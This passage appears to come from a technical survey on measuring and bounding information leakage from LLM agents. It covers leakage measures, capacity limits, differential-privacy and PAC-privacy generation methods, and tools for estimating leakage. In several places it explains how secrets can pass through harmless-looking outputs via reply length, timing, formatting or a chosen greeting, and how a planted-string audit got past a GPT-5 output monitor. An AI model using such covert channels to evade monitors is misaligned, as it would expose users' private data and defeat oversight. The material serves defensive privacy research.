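| 2 | 2% | 20% | 11.8% | 3.32 bits | 2.56 bits |
| 3 | 3% | 30% | 12.7% | 3.32 bits | 2.08 bits |
| 10 | 10% | 100% | 19.0% | 3.32 bits | 0.93 bits |

The ranking of the two agents reverses at the second guess. Each extra guess raises the observer's chance of finding Agent A's code by ten percentage points, because it tests one of the ten codes still possible. With Agent B, an extra guess adds nothing in the runs that reveal the code and one point in the others, for an average of 0.9 points. Agent A is therefore the greater concern if the observer is expected to have several tries.

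If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, we can set the gain to 1 for a right guess, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for not guessing. Without any output, the observer does best not to guess, so the expected gain is 0. Leakage then has to be the difference between the expected gains with and without the output, since their ratio would divide by zero. After A's output, a guess would still be wrong nine times out of ten, so the observer still doesn't guess and A's leakage is 0. With B, the observer guesses only on seeing the code, so the expected gain and the leakage are both 0.1. Smith discusses the same trade-off for the program that prints multiples of 8 and a program that always prints all but the last three bits. They have almost the same min-entropy leakage, and which is worse depends on whether the observer gets several guesses or fears an alarm.

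According to *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020), earlier work proved that the framework covers every vulnerability measure that satisfies a few basic axioms, because each can be expressed with some gain function. Soares and colleagues explain that Shannon entropy also fits. It corresponds to an observer who announces a probability for every possible value and whose loss is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability given to the true one. Mutual information therefore corresponds to an observer scored on how good its probabilities are, and min-entropy leakage to one scored on a single guess.

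These two scores can disagree widely, as results by Fairoze and colleagues show. Their decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test set from the harmless outputs of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The decoders' cross-entropy, which is the average loss just described, summed over the two digits, was 2.06 bits for Opus and 0.54 bits for Gemini. A decoder with no information about the secret would score 6.64 bits. For Grok 4, decoders got 94.5% of digits right, yet the best cross-entropy was 5.21 bits, which alone would suggest that Grok 4 had kept most of its secret. The scores can differ because a decoder can rank the right digit first every time while giving it a probability of only about one half, which adds one bit per digit to the cross-entropy. The researchers also picked the best set-up for each score separately, so the two numbers for a model may come from different prompts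 or decoders.

### Inferring a yes-or-no fact

Often an observer wants to know whether something is true rather than what a value is. The usual measure for this is the observer's advantage:

$$\text{Adv} = P(\text{observer says yes} \mid \text{true}) - P(\text{observer says yes} \mid \text{false}).$$

The probabilities are the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The advantage measures how well the output separates the cases in which the fact holds from those in which it doesn't. It has no unit, and it is 0 for an observer who ignores the output, including one who always says yes, and 1 for an observer who is never wrong.

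The advantage depends on which fact the analyst picks. Agent A's output gives an advantage of 1 for "the code is below 50", because the first digit determines the answer, and 0 for "the code is even", because the first digit doesn't help. Agent B gives an advantage of 0.1 for either fact, because the observer can answer with certainty in a tenth of the runs.

The advantage can also detect leakage that min-entropy leakage misses. In the meeting example, the colleague's probability for a job interview rose from 25% to 33% when the assistant offered the following week, and would have fallen to 20% if it had offered an earlier day. "No interview" is the best guess before the offer and after either offer, so the chance of a correct guess stays at 75% and the min-entropy leakage about this fact is exactly zero. The mutual information is 0.016 bits. A colleague who suspects an interview whenever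 the assistant offers the following week has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 33%, which gives an advantage of 0.17.

Fairoze and colleagues used this measure for free-text memories about users, which they turned into 15 yes-or-no facts about things like health conditions and financial events. A classifier trained on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs had an advantage of 0.319, compared with 0.058 for an LLM judge that only read the text for disclosures. Much of this gap arises because the classifier predicts "yes" more often. Its true positive rate was 63.8%, which implies a false positive rate of about 32%, while the judge's false positive rate was 2.4%. When the researchers matched the classifier's false positive rate to the judge's, its true positive rate dropped to 14.0%, against the judge's 8.2%. The classifier still found 1.7 times as many true cases, but this is a smaller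 lead than the advantages suggest.

Both rates are conditional on the truth, so the advantage doesn't depend on how common the fact is. This makes the advantage easy to compare across groups of people, but how much an observer can infer about one person does depend on how common the fact is. If a health condition affects one person in a hundred, a yes from the classifier at its original setting raises the probability to only 2%. At the cautious setting, a yes raises it to 5.6%. An observer looking for a few people to target would therefore prefer the cautious setting, even though its advantage is about a third as large.

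### The average run and the run that happened

The averages describe Agent B's individual runs poorly. The observer gains all 6.64 bits if a run reveals the code and none otherwise, so no run leaks 0.66 bits. Soares and colleagues distinguish a static view of leakage, which covers all possible outputs, from a dynamic view, which covers only the output that occurred. The static view suits a decision about whether to run a system at all, and the dynamic view suits a monitor that may have to stop a run.

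The static view need not use an average. The analyst can take the most revealing output instead, which gives a vulnerability of 10% for Agent A and 100% for Agent B. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, show why this can matter with two channels for a secret that has three equally likely values. An observer of either channel guesses the secret two times out of three, so both have one bit of min-entropy leakage. In one of them every output leaves the observer equally unsure. In the other, one output in six reveals the secret completely. The authors doubt that an average guarantee is enough for areas such as healthcare, and propose a measure for each output y:

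$$\ell(y) = \log_2 \max_x \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}.$$

Pointwise maximal leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which the output raises the probability of any value of the secret. Agent A scores 3.32 bits in every run, and Agent B scores either 6.64 or 0, depending on the run. Saeidian and colleagues prove that this is the most the output can leak to any of a large class of observers, whatever function of the secret they want to guess. A defender who uses this measure doesn't have to choose a gain function, but the result still depends on the prior.

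It also allows guarantees of different strictness. A defender can require that no output leaks more than a set limit, or that outputs exceed the limit with at most some small probability. Agent B fails every strict limit below 6.64 bits, but meets a limit of zero if the defender tolerates exceptions in 10% of runs. Later processing of the output can break the looser guarantee, even when done by someone who has no access to the secret.

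Subtracting entropies doesn't work for a single run, because the observer can end up less certain but better informed, like the attacker in the earlier password example. In a similar case from Soares and colleagues, the secret is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each, and a program reports only whether it is 00. A report that it is not raises the entropy from 0.67 bits to 1, which would make the leakage −0.33 bits. Their alternative compares how well the old and the new beliefs do when judged against the new one. For entropy this gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

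$$D = \sum_x p(x \mid y) \log_2 \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)},$$

which is 3 bits here and can't be negative. Averaged over both possible reports, the two methods give the same mutual information, 0.54 bits, so the fault shows up only in individual runs.

Extra noise can also increase leakage in a single run. In another of their examples, a company reports whether its health database contains a case of some disease, and gives the wrong answer a third of the time. Engineers add a filter that passes on every "no" and changes half of the "yes" answers to "no". On average the filter reduces leakage. But if the true answer is "no" and the company's noise has changed it to "yes", the filter may change it back, so an observer who would have guessed wrong now guesses right.

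### What the prior changes

All the figures for Agents A and B assume a random code, but people who choose their own codes often pick dates. If the observer knows that the code is a day of the month, from 01 to 31, with each day equally likely, the entropy is 4.95 bits instead of 6.64, and a blind guess succeeds 3.2% of the time instead of 1%.

Agent A's first digit can now only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The observer guesses one day for each possible first digit and is right for 4 of the 31 days, a 12.9% chance. That is four times the blind chance, or two bits of min-entropy leakage, compared with 3.32 bits for a random code. The leakage has gone down while the observer's chance of knowing the code has gone up, from 10% to 12.9%, because the observer knew more to begin with. For Agent B, the chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/31, which is also exactly 4/31, so the two agents now tie, although neither has changed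 its behaviour. By mutual information, A still leaks more, 1.83 bits against 0.50.

The observer's prior may also be wrong. A colleague who believes that the code is Keller's birthday will keep trying the wrong numbers if Keller has since changed it. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone propose a variant of min-entropy leakage that takes such beliefs into account, because information from social networks and forums is often inaccurate or outdated. But a defender who relies on an observer's mistakes takes a risk, because the observer may correct them. A defender can avoid choosing a prior by computing the maximum leakage over all priors, which is the channel's capacity.

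Everyone can at least agree on the list of possible values for a code, but not for a medical letter. An analyst could treat every possible text of the letter as a value and take the probabilities from a language model, but the result would mostly measure wording. Suppose the exact text of a letter carries 500 bits of uncertainty, and 3 of those bits concern which of eight conditions the patient has. A reply that reveals the diagnosis would leak less than 1% of the 500 bits. A reply that reveals the clinic's standard closing paragraph might leak far more without revealing anything about the patient.

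If the analyst lists only the eight conditions, the figure becomes meaningful. But another analyst might split one condition into three, or add "healthy" with a probability of 90%. Either change alters the prior and therefore the leakage.

### Credit for a paraphrase

A measure that requires an observer to guess the secret exactly can understate leakage when an agent paraphrases what it reads. Suppose the secret is the calendar sentence "Anna Keller has a job interview at Norbank on Friday". Someone who has read a perfect paraphrase may know everything of interest and still fail to guess the sentence word for word, because the entry could have used any of twenty wordings. A gain function can fix this by awarding a gain of 1 for any guess that means the same as the true sentence, so that the paraphrase counts in full.

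Measuring leakage from summaries requires giving partial credit for partly correct guesses. Suppose Keller's Friday entry is a dental appointment with probability 50%, a holiday with probability 25%, or an interview at one of five banks with probability 5% each. If the entry is an interview, the assistant writes "Keller wants to change employers". Otherwise, it writes "Keller is away". The observer guesses the entry, including the bank if it is an interview. A correct guess scores 1, and guessing an interview but naming the wrong bank scores c, which is between 0 and 1.

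With no output the observer guesses the dentist, for an expected gain of 0.5. (At c = 1, guessing an interview would earn only 0.25.) After "Keller is away", which happens 75% of the time, the dentist is still the best guess and contributes 0.5 to the average. After the summary, the observer names one of the five banks, gets it right one time in five and otherwise earns c. This contributes 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.8c), so

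$$V_g(X \mid Y) = 0.55 + 0.2c.$$

If only the full answer counts (c = 0), the leakage is log<sub>2</sub>(0.55/0.5) = 0.14 bits. With half credit it is 0.38 bits, and if the bank doesn't matter at all it is 0.58 bits. The assistant's sentence is the same in each case, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from how much we decide the bank's name matters.

A careless choice of gain function can even give zero leakage when the output reveals the secret. Suppose the observer is Keller's manager, who cares only about interviews, and the analyst awards 1 for correctly saying "interview" and 0 for everything else. With no output, the manager does best to say "interview" every time, for an expected gain of 0.25. After the assistant's sentence, the expected gain is still 0.25, so the measured leakage is zero even though the sentence tells the manager whether there is an interview. This happens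 because the scoring doesn't penalize false accusations. If each one scores −1, the manager does best to say nothing without evidence, and the assistant's output raises the expected gain from 0 to 0.25.

To measure g-leakage on real texts, an analyst would have to set a gain for every pair of a guess and a true value. An LLM judge or embedding similarity could supply the gains, but any errors would carry over into the leakage figure. For example, embeddings can give a sentence and its negation a high similarity score. A gain function makes explicit how much each guess is worth, so others can inspect and dispute it. An analyst who reports g-leakage should therefore publish the gain function and show how the result changes under plausible alternatives.

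| Measure | What it tells a defender | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | How many bits of uncertainty the output removes on average | Rates rare but complete disclosures as small |
| Min-entropy leakage | By what factor the output raises the chance of one correct guess | Ignores changes that leave the best guess the same, and doesn't predict repeated queries |
| g-leakage | How much the output helps an observer with a stated goal | A poorly chosen gain function can hide a full disclosure |
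| Inference advantage | How well the output separates cases where a fact is true from cases where it is false | Covers only the chosen fact, and hides how common the fact is and how many false alarms occur |
| Leakage of a single output | How much the observer could gain from this run | Gives no indication of how often such a run occurs |

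## Bounds that hold for any model

Every measure so far starts from the channel table, which nobody can write out for a model call that returns free text. But some limits on leakage depend only on what each step can read, how many different outputs it can produce, and how much the software lets the secret change the output probabilities. These limits hold whatever happens inside the model, even if an attacker has trained it to leak the secret.

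### Rewriting without access to the secret

Suppose an assistant that has read Keller's calendar drafts a reply, and a second model polishes the draft without seeing anything else. The data-processing inequality says that the polished reply can't leak more about the calendar, on average, than the draft did. Let C be the channel from the secret x to the draft y, and D the channel from the draft to the reply z. Because the second model sees only the draft, the probability of reply z given secret x is the sum of C<sub>x,y</sub>D<sub>y,z</sub> over all drafts. For any gain function g,

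$$V_g(X \mid Z) = \sum_z \max_w \sum_x p(x)\, g(w,x) \sum_y C_{x,y} D_{y,z} \;\le\; \sum_y \sum_z D_{y,z} \max_w \sum_x p(x)\, g(w,x)\, C_{x,y} = V_g(X \mid Y).$$

The middle step holds because the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, and the last step holds because each row of D adds up to 1. Exact guessing is a special case. Scoring the observer by the logarithm of its stated probabilities gives the version for mutual information, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Informally, the bound holds because anyone who has the draft could run the second model on it themselves.

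The inequality requires that the second model have no other source of information about the secret. The second model can add leakage if it shares a memory with the first, can search the same calendar, or even just has related data. For example, an editor model that has seen Keller's correspondence with Norbank might change "Keller is away" in a draft to "Keller is away for an interview".

The inequality also doesn't show how much leakage a rewrite removes. A reversible rewrite such as Base64 removes none, because the inequality applies to decoding as well, so the two texts leak equally. If an assistant signals that the secret code is even by opening with "Hi", an editor that standardizes greetings destroys the signal, while one that preserves the writer's tone may keep it. A defender who adds a rewriting step therefore knows only that it won't increase leakage on average.

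### Counting the possible outputs

The min-capacity of a channel is its largest min-entropy leakage over all priors. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, gives a simple formula for it, which goes back to Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi:

$$\text{min-capacity} = \log_2 \sum_y \max_x C_{x,y}.$$

Min-capacity is the logarithm of the sum of the largest entries in each column of the channel table. The observer's chance of guessing correctly after seeing the output is the sum over y of max<sub>x</sub> p(x)C<sub>x,y</sub>. Replacing each p(x) with the largest prior probability never decreases this sum, so the output multiplies the observer's chance by at most the sum of the column maxima. When all secret values are equally likely, it multiplies the chance by exactly that amount.

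In the meeting example, the largest chance of "earlier" was 0.9 and the largest chance of "next week" was 0.8. They add up to 1.7, so the min-capacity is 0.77 bits. With the colleague's actual prior, the reply raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 65%, a leak of 0.38 bits.

No probability exceeds 1, so the sum can't exceed the number of columns. The min-capacity is therefore at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. A defender can apply this limit without knowing any entry in the table.

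The limit also applies to observers with other goals. The 2012 paper that introduced g-leakage proved that no gain function gives a channel a larger capacity than its min-capacity, a result that Mestel calls the "miracle" theorem. The proof uses an upper bound on posterior g-vulnerability. If gains are never negative, replacing every C<sub>x,y</sub> in the formula with the largest entry in its column can't lower the result, which becomes the prior g-vulnerability times the sum of the column maxima. The theorem doesn't cover scores that penalize wrong guesses with negative gains, for which the ratio of posterior to prior g-vulnerability may be undefined.

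Mestel also shows that the same limit applies to secrets that are only correlated with the channel's input. For example, an assistant that answers one yes-or-no question about a medical letter leaks at most one bit about the diagnosis, the wording, or a relative's inherited risk, so the defender doesn't need to decide which of these is the secret.

The table shows what the limit allows for the two-digit code and the nine-digit number, assuming all values are equally likely and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

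| Output | Possible outputs | Maximum leakage | Best chance of guessing the code | Best chance of guessing the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit | 2% | 2 in a billion |
| One of eight options | 8 | 3 bits | 8% | 8 in a billion |
| A date within a year and a half-hour slot | 17,520 | 14.1 bits | 100% | 1 in 57,000 |
| One free token | 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
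| 200 free tokens | 10<sup>1000</sup> | 3,322 bits | 100% | 100% |

The limit is useless for 200 free tokens, because 3,322 bits is over a hundred times the 29.9 bits of the nine-digit number. Two free tokens have enough capacity for the number, and a harmless-looking appointment form has enough for the code. Even one bit is enough to reveal a yes-or-no secret, such as the result of an HIV test.

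### A narrow step inside a longer process

Capacity and the data-processing inequality are more useful together. Suppose an isolated model reads the private data and answers yes or no, and another model writes a 200-token email knowing only that answer. The email could carry up to 3,322 bits, but it leaks at most one bit about the private data, because it depends on that data only through the yes-or-no answer.

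FIDES can add such a step by restricting the answers of its second model, which is isolated from the tools. Costa and colleagues propose doing this with constrained decoding, which lets the model generate only tokens that fit the required format. The answer's type becomes part of its label, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer where it would block free text.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The planner fetches the emails into a variable without reading them. It queries the isolated model for whether there is a meeting request, allows only yes or no, and reads the answer. If the answer is yes, it has the isolated model extract the event details into a second variable, which it passes to the calendar tool unread. The emails can influence the planner's decision by at most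 one bit.

The example is meant to limit manipulation by hostile emails, but the same count limits what the planner's decision can disclose about the emails. The event's title and description are free text from the emails, so that limit doesn't apply to them, and the tool call needs a separate check on the variable's label if the calendar sends invitations to outsiders. The experiments on AgentDojo left out constrained decoding because most of the tasks didn't need it, so the completion rates for FIDES don't show how many tasks an agent could still do with answers this short.

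### Length, timing and silence

The number of possible outputs has to include everything the observer can distinguish. An assistant that may answer yes, answer no or not reply has three outputs and a capacity of 1.58 bits. If the observer can also sort the delay before a yes or no into ten ranges, the two answers become 20 outputs, which can carry 4.3 bits. The length of a reply alone can carry the two-digit code, since a reply of 1 to 200 tokens has 200 possible lengths, or 7.6 bits. This matters if someone can see the size of encrypted messages but can't read them.

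Models do use some of this capacity. Fairoze and colleagues list response length, formatting and style among the properties that vary with a secret in the context. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and network packet size from FIDES's guarantee. To restore a one-bit limit, the software around the model would have to send a fixed-size answer at a fixed time, even when the model fails.

### Limiting how far the secret shifts the probabilities

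Long outputs can be safe if the secret hardly changes their probabilities. Differential privacy turns this idea into a guarantee. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Let the secret be the record that differs, and set δ to zero. The condition then says that no output is more than e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely under one secret value as under another. Pick any value x<sub>0</sub>. Every column maximum is at most e<sup>ε</sup> times the entry for x<sub>0</sub>, so

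$$\sum_y \max_x C_{x,y} \le e^{\varepsilon} \sum_y C_{x_0,y} = e^{\varepsilon},$$

and the min-capacity is at most ε log<sub>2</sub> e, or about 1.44ε bits, however many outputs there are. *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (2022) reviews an earlier result that links the two theories in this way. The row for x<sub>0</sub> can also be the output distribution of a model from whose context the secret has been removed. Several of the methods below use this as their point of comparison.

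For text, the ratios multiply across tokens. Suppose each token satisfies the condition with ε = 0.1, so that a token with a probability of 20% under one secret has at most 22.1% under another. Over 200 tokens, ε adds up to 20, which limits the leak to 28.9 bits. An observer's chance of guessing the nine-digit number could then rise from one in a billion to 49%. For the two-digit code, the limit becomes useless after 46 tokens. Keeping a 200-token reply below one bit would require an ε of about 0.0035 per token, which lets a probability of 20% rise to only 20.07%.

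These are worst cases, in which every token shifts the odds as far as it can in the observer's favor. Knowing the number of possible values gives a somewhat tighter limit. With n equally likely values, the posterior probability of any one is at most e<sup>ε</sup>/(e<sup>ε</sup> + n − 1). For the nine-digit number, this lowers the limit from 49% to 33%. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) proves a tight bound for whole databases that depends on ε, the number of people and the number of values each person's record can take.

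The other parameter, δ, can matter more than ε. Applying the definition to the set of outputs after which the observer would guess x, and averaging over x, gives

$$V(X \mid Y) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, V(X) + \delta.$$

With δ = 0.001, the guarantee allows an observer to guess the nine-digit number correctly one time in a thousand, even if ε is zero. That is a million times the success rate of a blind guess, or 19.9 bits of leakage.

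### Differential privacy for data in the context

An LLM already samples its tokens at random, so one way to bound leakage is to limit the scores it samples from. DP-Prompt, a method from 2023, clips every score to a fixed range. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) tested it on paraphrases of court documents. The text was garbled when the range was narrow. It was readable with a wide range and a low temperature, but ε then exceeded 100,000 for outputs of up to 900 tokens. An ε that large allows a leak of at least 144,000 bits, roughly ten times what 900 unrestricted tokens can carry, so counting the possible outputs gives a better guarantee.

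DP-Fusion, a method from Thareja and colleagues, first tags the sensitive words in a document, such as names and dates. For each new token, the model computes one distribution from the document without any of these words and another with them included. DP-Fusion then samples the token from a mixture of the two that gives the second as much weight as possible while staying within a set distance of the first. If there are several groups of sensitive words, it computes a mixture for each group and samples from their average. Placeholders of equal length replace the removed words, so the length of the gap reveals nothing.

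The experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B and cases from the European Court of Human Rights. An attacker saw a paraphrase and tried to pick the removed words from five candidates, so a random guess would succeed 20% of the time. Lower perplexity means the method predicts the original document better.

| Method | Perplexity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the full document | 1.03 | 46–63% |
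| Paraphrase with sensitive words removed | 1.46 | 27–29% |
| DP-Fusion, strict setting | 1.46 | 26–27% |
| DP-Fusion, loose setting | 1.43 | 29% |

DP-Fusion clearly protects the sensitive words better than an ordinary paraphrase does, but it barely improves on removing them. An LLM judge preferred its paraphrases to the redacted ones 45% of the time at the strict setting and 56% at the loose one. Thareja and colleagues expect a larger benefit for documents with more sensitive words. Attacks on the redacted version probably did better than chance because attackers can partly infer the missing words from the surrounding text.

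The formal guarantee explains little of this protection. The reported ε ranges from 16 to 66 (23 to 95 bits), with δ = 0.001. Even the low end is more than the 2.3 bits an attacker needs to identify the secret among five candidates. The guarantee also covers only the words the tagger marks, and an off-the-shelf tagger missed 3.9% of the words it should have marked.

Stronger guarantees are easier to achieve when the output should reflect many documents rather than one. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) generates synthetic texts that resemble a batch of private ones. For each token, the model computes its scores once without any private text and once with each document. The software clips each document's effect on the scores, averages the effects and adds the average to the scores computed without private text. For a fixed privacy budget, the shift that one document may cause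 is inversely proportional to the square root of the generated text's length. A larger batch doesn't increase that shift, but the effects of documents that shift the scores in the same direction add up. The method can therefore reproduce what many hospital records have in common, but not an appointment that appears in only one patient's record.

With ε = 10 and δ = 10<sup>−6</sup>, synthetic discharge summaries scored about 71–74% on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles real text. Summaries written without any private records scored 68.6%. The improvement of a few points required 8 to 16 model calls per token.

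Adding the noise before the final answer is generated keeps the privacy loss from growing with each token. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a system that protects a database from which a model retrieves documents. The system generates several responses from the retrieved documents, selects the most frequent keywords in a differentially private way, and puts only these keywords into the final prompt. The final answer then adds no privacy loss, by the data-processing inequality, which the differential privacy literature calls the post-processing property.

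Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DP-MIND*, apply the noise to the document itself. A program on the user's computer adds noise to each word's embedding and replaces the word with the one nearest the result. An external model reads the altered document in chunks, takes notes and answers a question from them. The altered text's guarantee also covers the notes and the answer, because they depend only on that text. The guarantee is weaker for words that are further apart, since the probabilities of a given replacement for two words may differ by a factor of up to e<sup>εd</sup>, where d is the distance between their embeddings. "Dentist" is thus harder to distinguish from "doctor" than from "Norbank", and ε can't be converted into bits without knowing the distances.

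With a specially trained 7-billion-parameter model and documents of 7,000 tokens, 56% of answers contained the correct phrase at ε = 6, 76% at ε = 7 and 80% at ε = 8. With 1.8 million tokens, the figures were 39%, 59% and 63%. All these figures are for answers in which the local program has restored the original words. The program reads the private document to do this, so the method protects the user from the company that runs the model, but not from anyone an agent forwards the restored answer to.

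### Auditing the guarantees with planted strings

A differential privacy guarantee sets an upper limit on leakage, but actual leakage may be much smaller, or larger if the implementation has a bug. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) measure a lower bound on the actual leakage from methods that protect the worked examples in a prompt. In each run, there is a 50% chance that they replace one example with a planted string, such as 64 random hexadecimal digits. They ask the model to output one label if the string is present and another if it is not, then guess from the protected output whether the string was there.

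The true and false positive rates of these guesses give a lower limit on ε:

$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{ \ln \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}},\; \ln \frac{1-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{TPR}} \right\}.$$

If the auditor detects the string in 60% of the runs that contain it and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others, ε is at least ln 6, or 1.79. Sampling error aside, this result would disprove a claim that the method guarantees an ε of 1.

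Instructions to keep the examples secret failed completely. Having GPT-5 check each output for sensitive information and replace suspicious ones with "None" also failed completely. This check stopped an ordinary attack that asked for the private text, but the auditors needed only the harmless-looking label that their query produced.

Choi and colleagues also audited two differentially private methods. The one for classification splits the examples into ten groups, gets a label from the model for each group, adds noise to the vote counts and releases the label with the highest noisy count. The one for free text averages the embeddings of the ten groups' answers, adds noise, and returns the answer closest to that noisy average from several written without the private examples. In both cases the measured leakage increased with the guaranteed ε but levelled off well below it. The splitting seems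 to be responsible, since only one group contains the planted string and the other nine outvote it. With a single group, the measured and guaranteed values were close.

Splitting the examples also reduces quality. Even with no noise, both methods did worse than a model that saw all the examples at once. Classification accuracy rose steeply until the measured ε reached about 0.4 and then leveled off, while free-text quality hardly improved at any setting.

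The audit examines the noisy vote counts or the noisy average embedding, which a user would never see. By the data-processing inequality, the released answer can't leak more than these quantities, but it may leak less. The audit therefore tests the mathematical guarantee more directly than it measures what a user could learn.

### PAC privacy

Differential privacy sets its noise for the worst-case pair of databases. PAC privacy instead assumes a known distribution over possible secrets, measures how much the output varies across them, and adds only as much noise as that variation requires. It guarantees a limit on the mutual information between the secret and the output. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) applies PAC privacy to text from a language model fine-tuned on private data.

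The method forms 128 overlapping subsets of the private data, with each record in exactly half of them, and trains one version of the model on each subset. One version is the real one, and its identity is the secret. For every token, a public model proposes candidates and all 128 versions vote. The software adds noise to the real version's vote according to how much the versions disagree, then releases the winning token. When all versions agree, the vote reveals nothing about which is real, so it needs no noise. Over T tokens, the mutual information between the secret and the output is at most bT, where b is the chosen budget per token.

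This limit is strong when an observer is trying to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) converts mutual information, measured in nats (1.44 bits each), into a limit on the success rate of an observer who starts with a 50% chance of being right. A budget of 1/4 nat limits the success rate to 83.8%, and a budget of 1/1024 nat limits it to 52.2%. *PACZero* (2026) proves that the budget alone cannot give a tighter limit. With GPT-2 small, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani kept the limit at 51.08% over a million tokens while retaining 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning.

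Rare but complete disclosures add little to mutual information, so a one-bit limit on it would still let an agent reveal the nine-digit number in about one run out of thirty.

The guarantee is also limited to hiding which subset the real version was trained on. It doesn't protect data in the context window or the content of the training records. When Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made some versions memorise a planted string, the protected system emitted it about equally often whether or not the real version had memorised it. An observer couldn't tell from the output whether the string was in the real version's training data, but could still read the string.

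## Estimating leakage from sampled outputs

A 200-token reply can carry up to 3,322 bits. To estimate how many bits a real agent's reply actually carries, an experimenter can plant a known secret in the agent's context, record the output, and repeat with other secrets. The experimenter then calculates the estimate from a few thousand of these secret-output pairs. Researchers developed the estimation methods for conventional programs and for machine learning, and current experiments on language models build on them.

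### Counting

The most direct method fills in the channel table by counting. *LeakWatch* (Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic, 2014) describes a tool that does this for Java programs. An analyst marks which values are secret and which are visible, and the tool runs the program many times. It counts how often each secret occurs with each output, treats the frequencies as probabilities, and computes mutual information and min-entropy leakage with confidence intervals.

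In one test, four diners follow a protocol that should reveal whether one of them paid the bill, but not who. After 2,600 runs, the tool estimated that the protocol leaked 1.15 of a possible 2 bits of information about the payer's identity. The content of the messages revealed nothing, but the payer tended to send theirs late because sending the payment details took time. When the researchers made every diner wait 100 milliseconds, they found no leak in 5,700 runs.

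The statistics require that runs don't affect each other, so LeakWatch reloads the program's classes before each one. An agent similarly needs a new session with an empty memory for each run. The experimenter also has to treat all the visible output from a run as a single output. Chothia, Kawamoto and colleagues give an example in *Probabilistic Point-to-Point Information Leakage* of a program that shows a random bit, then shows whether the secret bit differs from it. The two outputs together reveal the secret bit, even though neither reveals anything about it alone. An agent's email and calendar invitation could together reveal a secret in the same way.

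Counting overestimates mutual information, because even in a program that leaks nothing, some outputs will by chance occur more often with some secrets. With |X| secrets, |Y| outputs and n runs, the average excess is about

$$\frac{(|X|-1)(|Y|-1)}{2n} \text{ nats.}$$

LeakWatch subtracts this amount and collects at least 4 × |X| × |Y| runs, enough to reduce the excess to 0.18 bits or less. For 100 codes and only 1,000 possible replies, that is 400,000 runs. Estimating min-entropy leakage usually requires many more runs.

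The method fails on long replies because almost every reply occurs only once. The table then pairs each reply with a single code, as if the reply had revealed it, so the uncorrected estimate is about 6.64 bits even if the agent ignores the code. On new replies, the table leads to an underestimate instead, because it has no entries for them and an observer who relies on it can only guess.

Counting still works on a simple feature of the text. One of Fairoze and colleagues' decoders counts how often each digit appears in the replies to each prompt. By the data-processing inequality, the full reply reveals at least as much about the secret as these frequencies.

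### Guessing from similar outputs

*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) estimates the observer's error from secret–output pairs and a measure of distance between outputs. For each new output, it guesses the secret of the nearest output in the training data, or takes a vote among several neighbours. The estimate is the error rate of these guesses on pairs kept out of training. The Bayes vulnerability is one minus the true minimum error.

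The nearest-neighbour method can need far fewer examples than counting. For a system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, where noise scatters the output around a point that depends on the secret, the nearest-neighbour estimate converged after 333 examples, while counting took 35,016. But in a system built so that adjacent outputs belonged to different secrets, the nearest-neighbour method needed 29,863 examples and counting needed 22,908. The No Free Lunch theorem in learning theory implies that no estimator is fastest for every system, so the tool runs several and keeps the one that converges first.

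It is hard to choose a suitable distance measure for text. By most measures, the nearest neighbour of a pancake recipe is another pancake recipe, regardless of which code was in the context. If the code affects only the greeting or the choice of quantities, differences in topic and wording will outweigh its effect on the distance.

F-BLEAU also gives no confidence intervals. Cherubin and colleagues applied it to the response times of European passports, where an attacker tries to tell whether they have seen a passport before. Blind guessing succeeds half the time. On two of the datasets, where an older tool had found no evidence of a leak, F-BLEAU's guesses were right 51% and 54% of the time. Cherubin and colleagues took this to demonstrate a working attack. But with about 1,000 examples, blind guessing would be right between 47% and 53% of the time in 95% of experiments. The 51% result is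 therefore no evidence of a leak, and the 54% result is weak evidence.

### Learning to score well

*Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* extends this approach to observers with other goals. Let f be any rule that turns an output into a guess. Its average gain on fresh pairs,

$$\hat V(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(f(y_i), x_i\big),$$

is an unbiased estimate of its expected gain, which can't exceed the true g-vulnerability because that is the gain of the best possible rule. To find a good rule, the method changes the training data so that an ordinary classifier learns to maximise the gain. Each pair (x, y) becomes g(w, x) copies of (w, y) for every guess w.

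Suppose that a guess that Keller has an interview earns full credit if it names the right bank and half credit if it names the wrong one. Doubling these gains turns them into whole numbers, 2 and 1. A run in which the entry was "interview at Norbank" then becomes two copies of the assistant's reply labelled "Norbank" and four more copies, each labelled with a different one of the other four banks.

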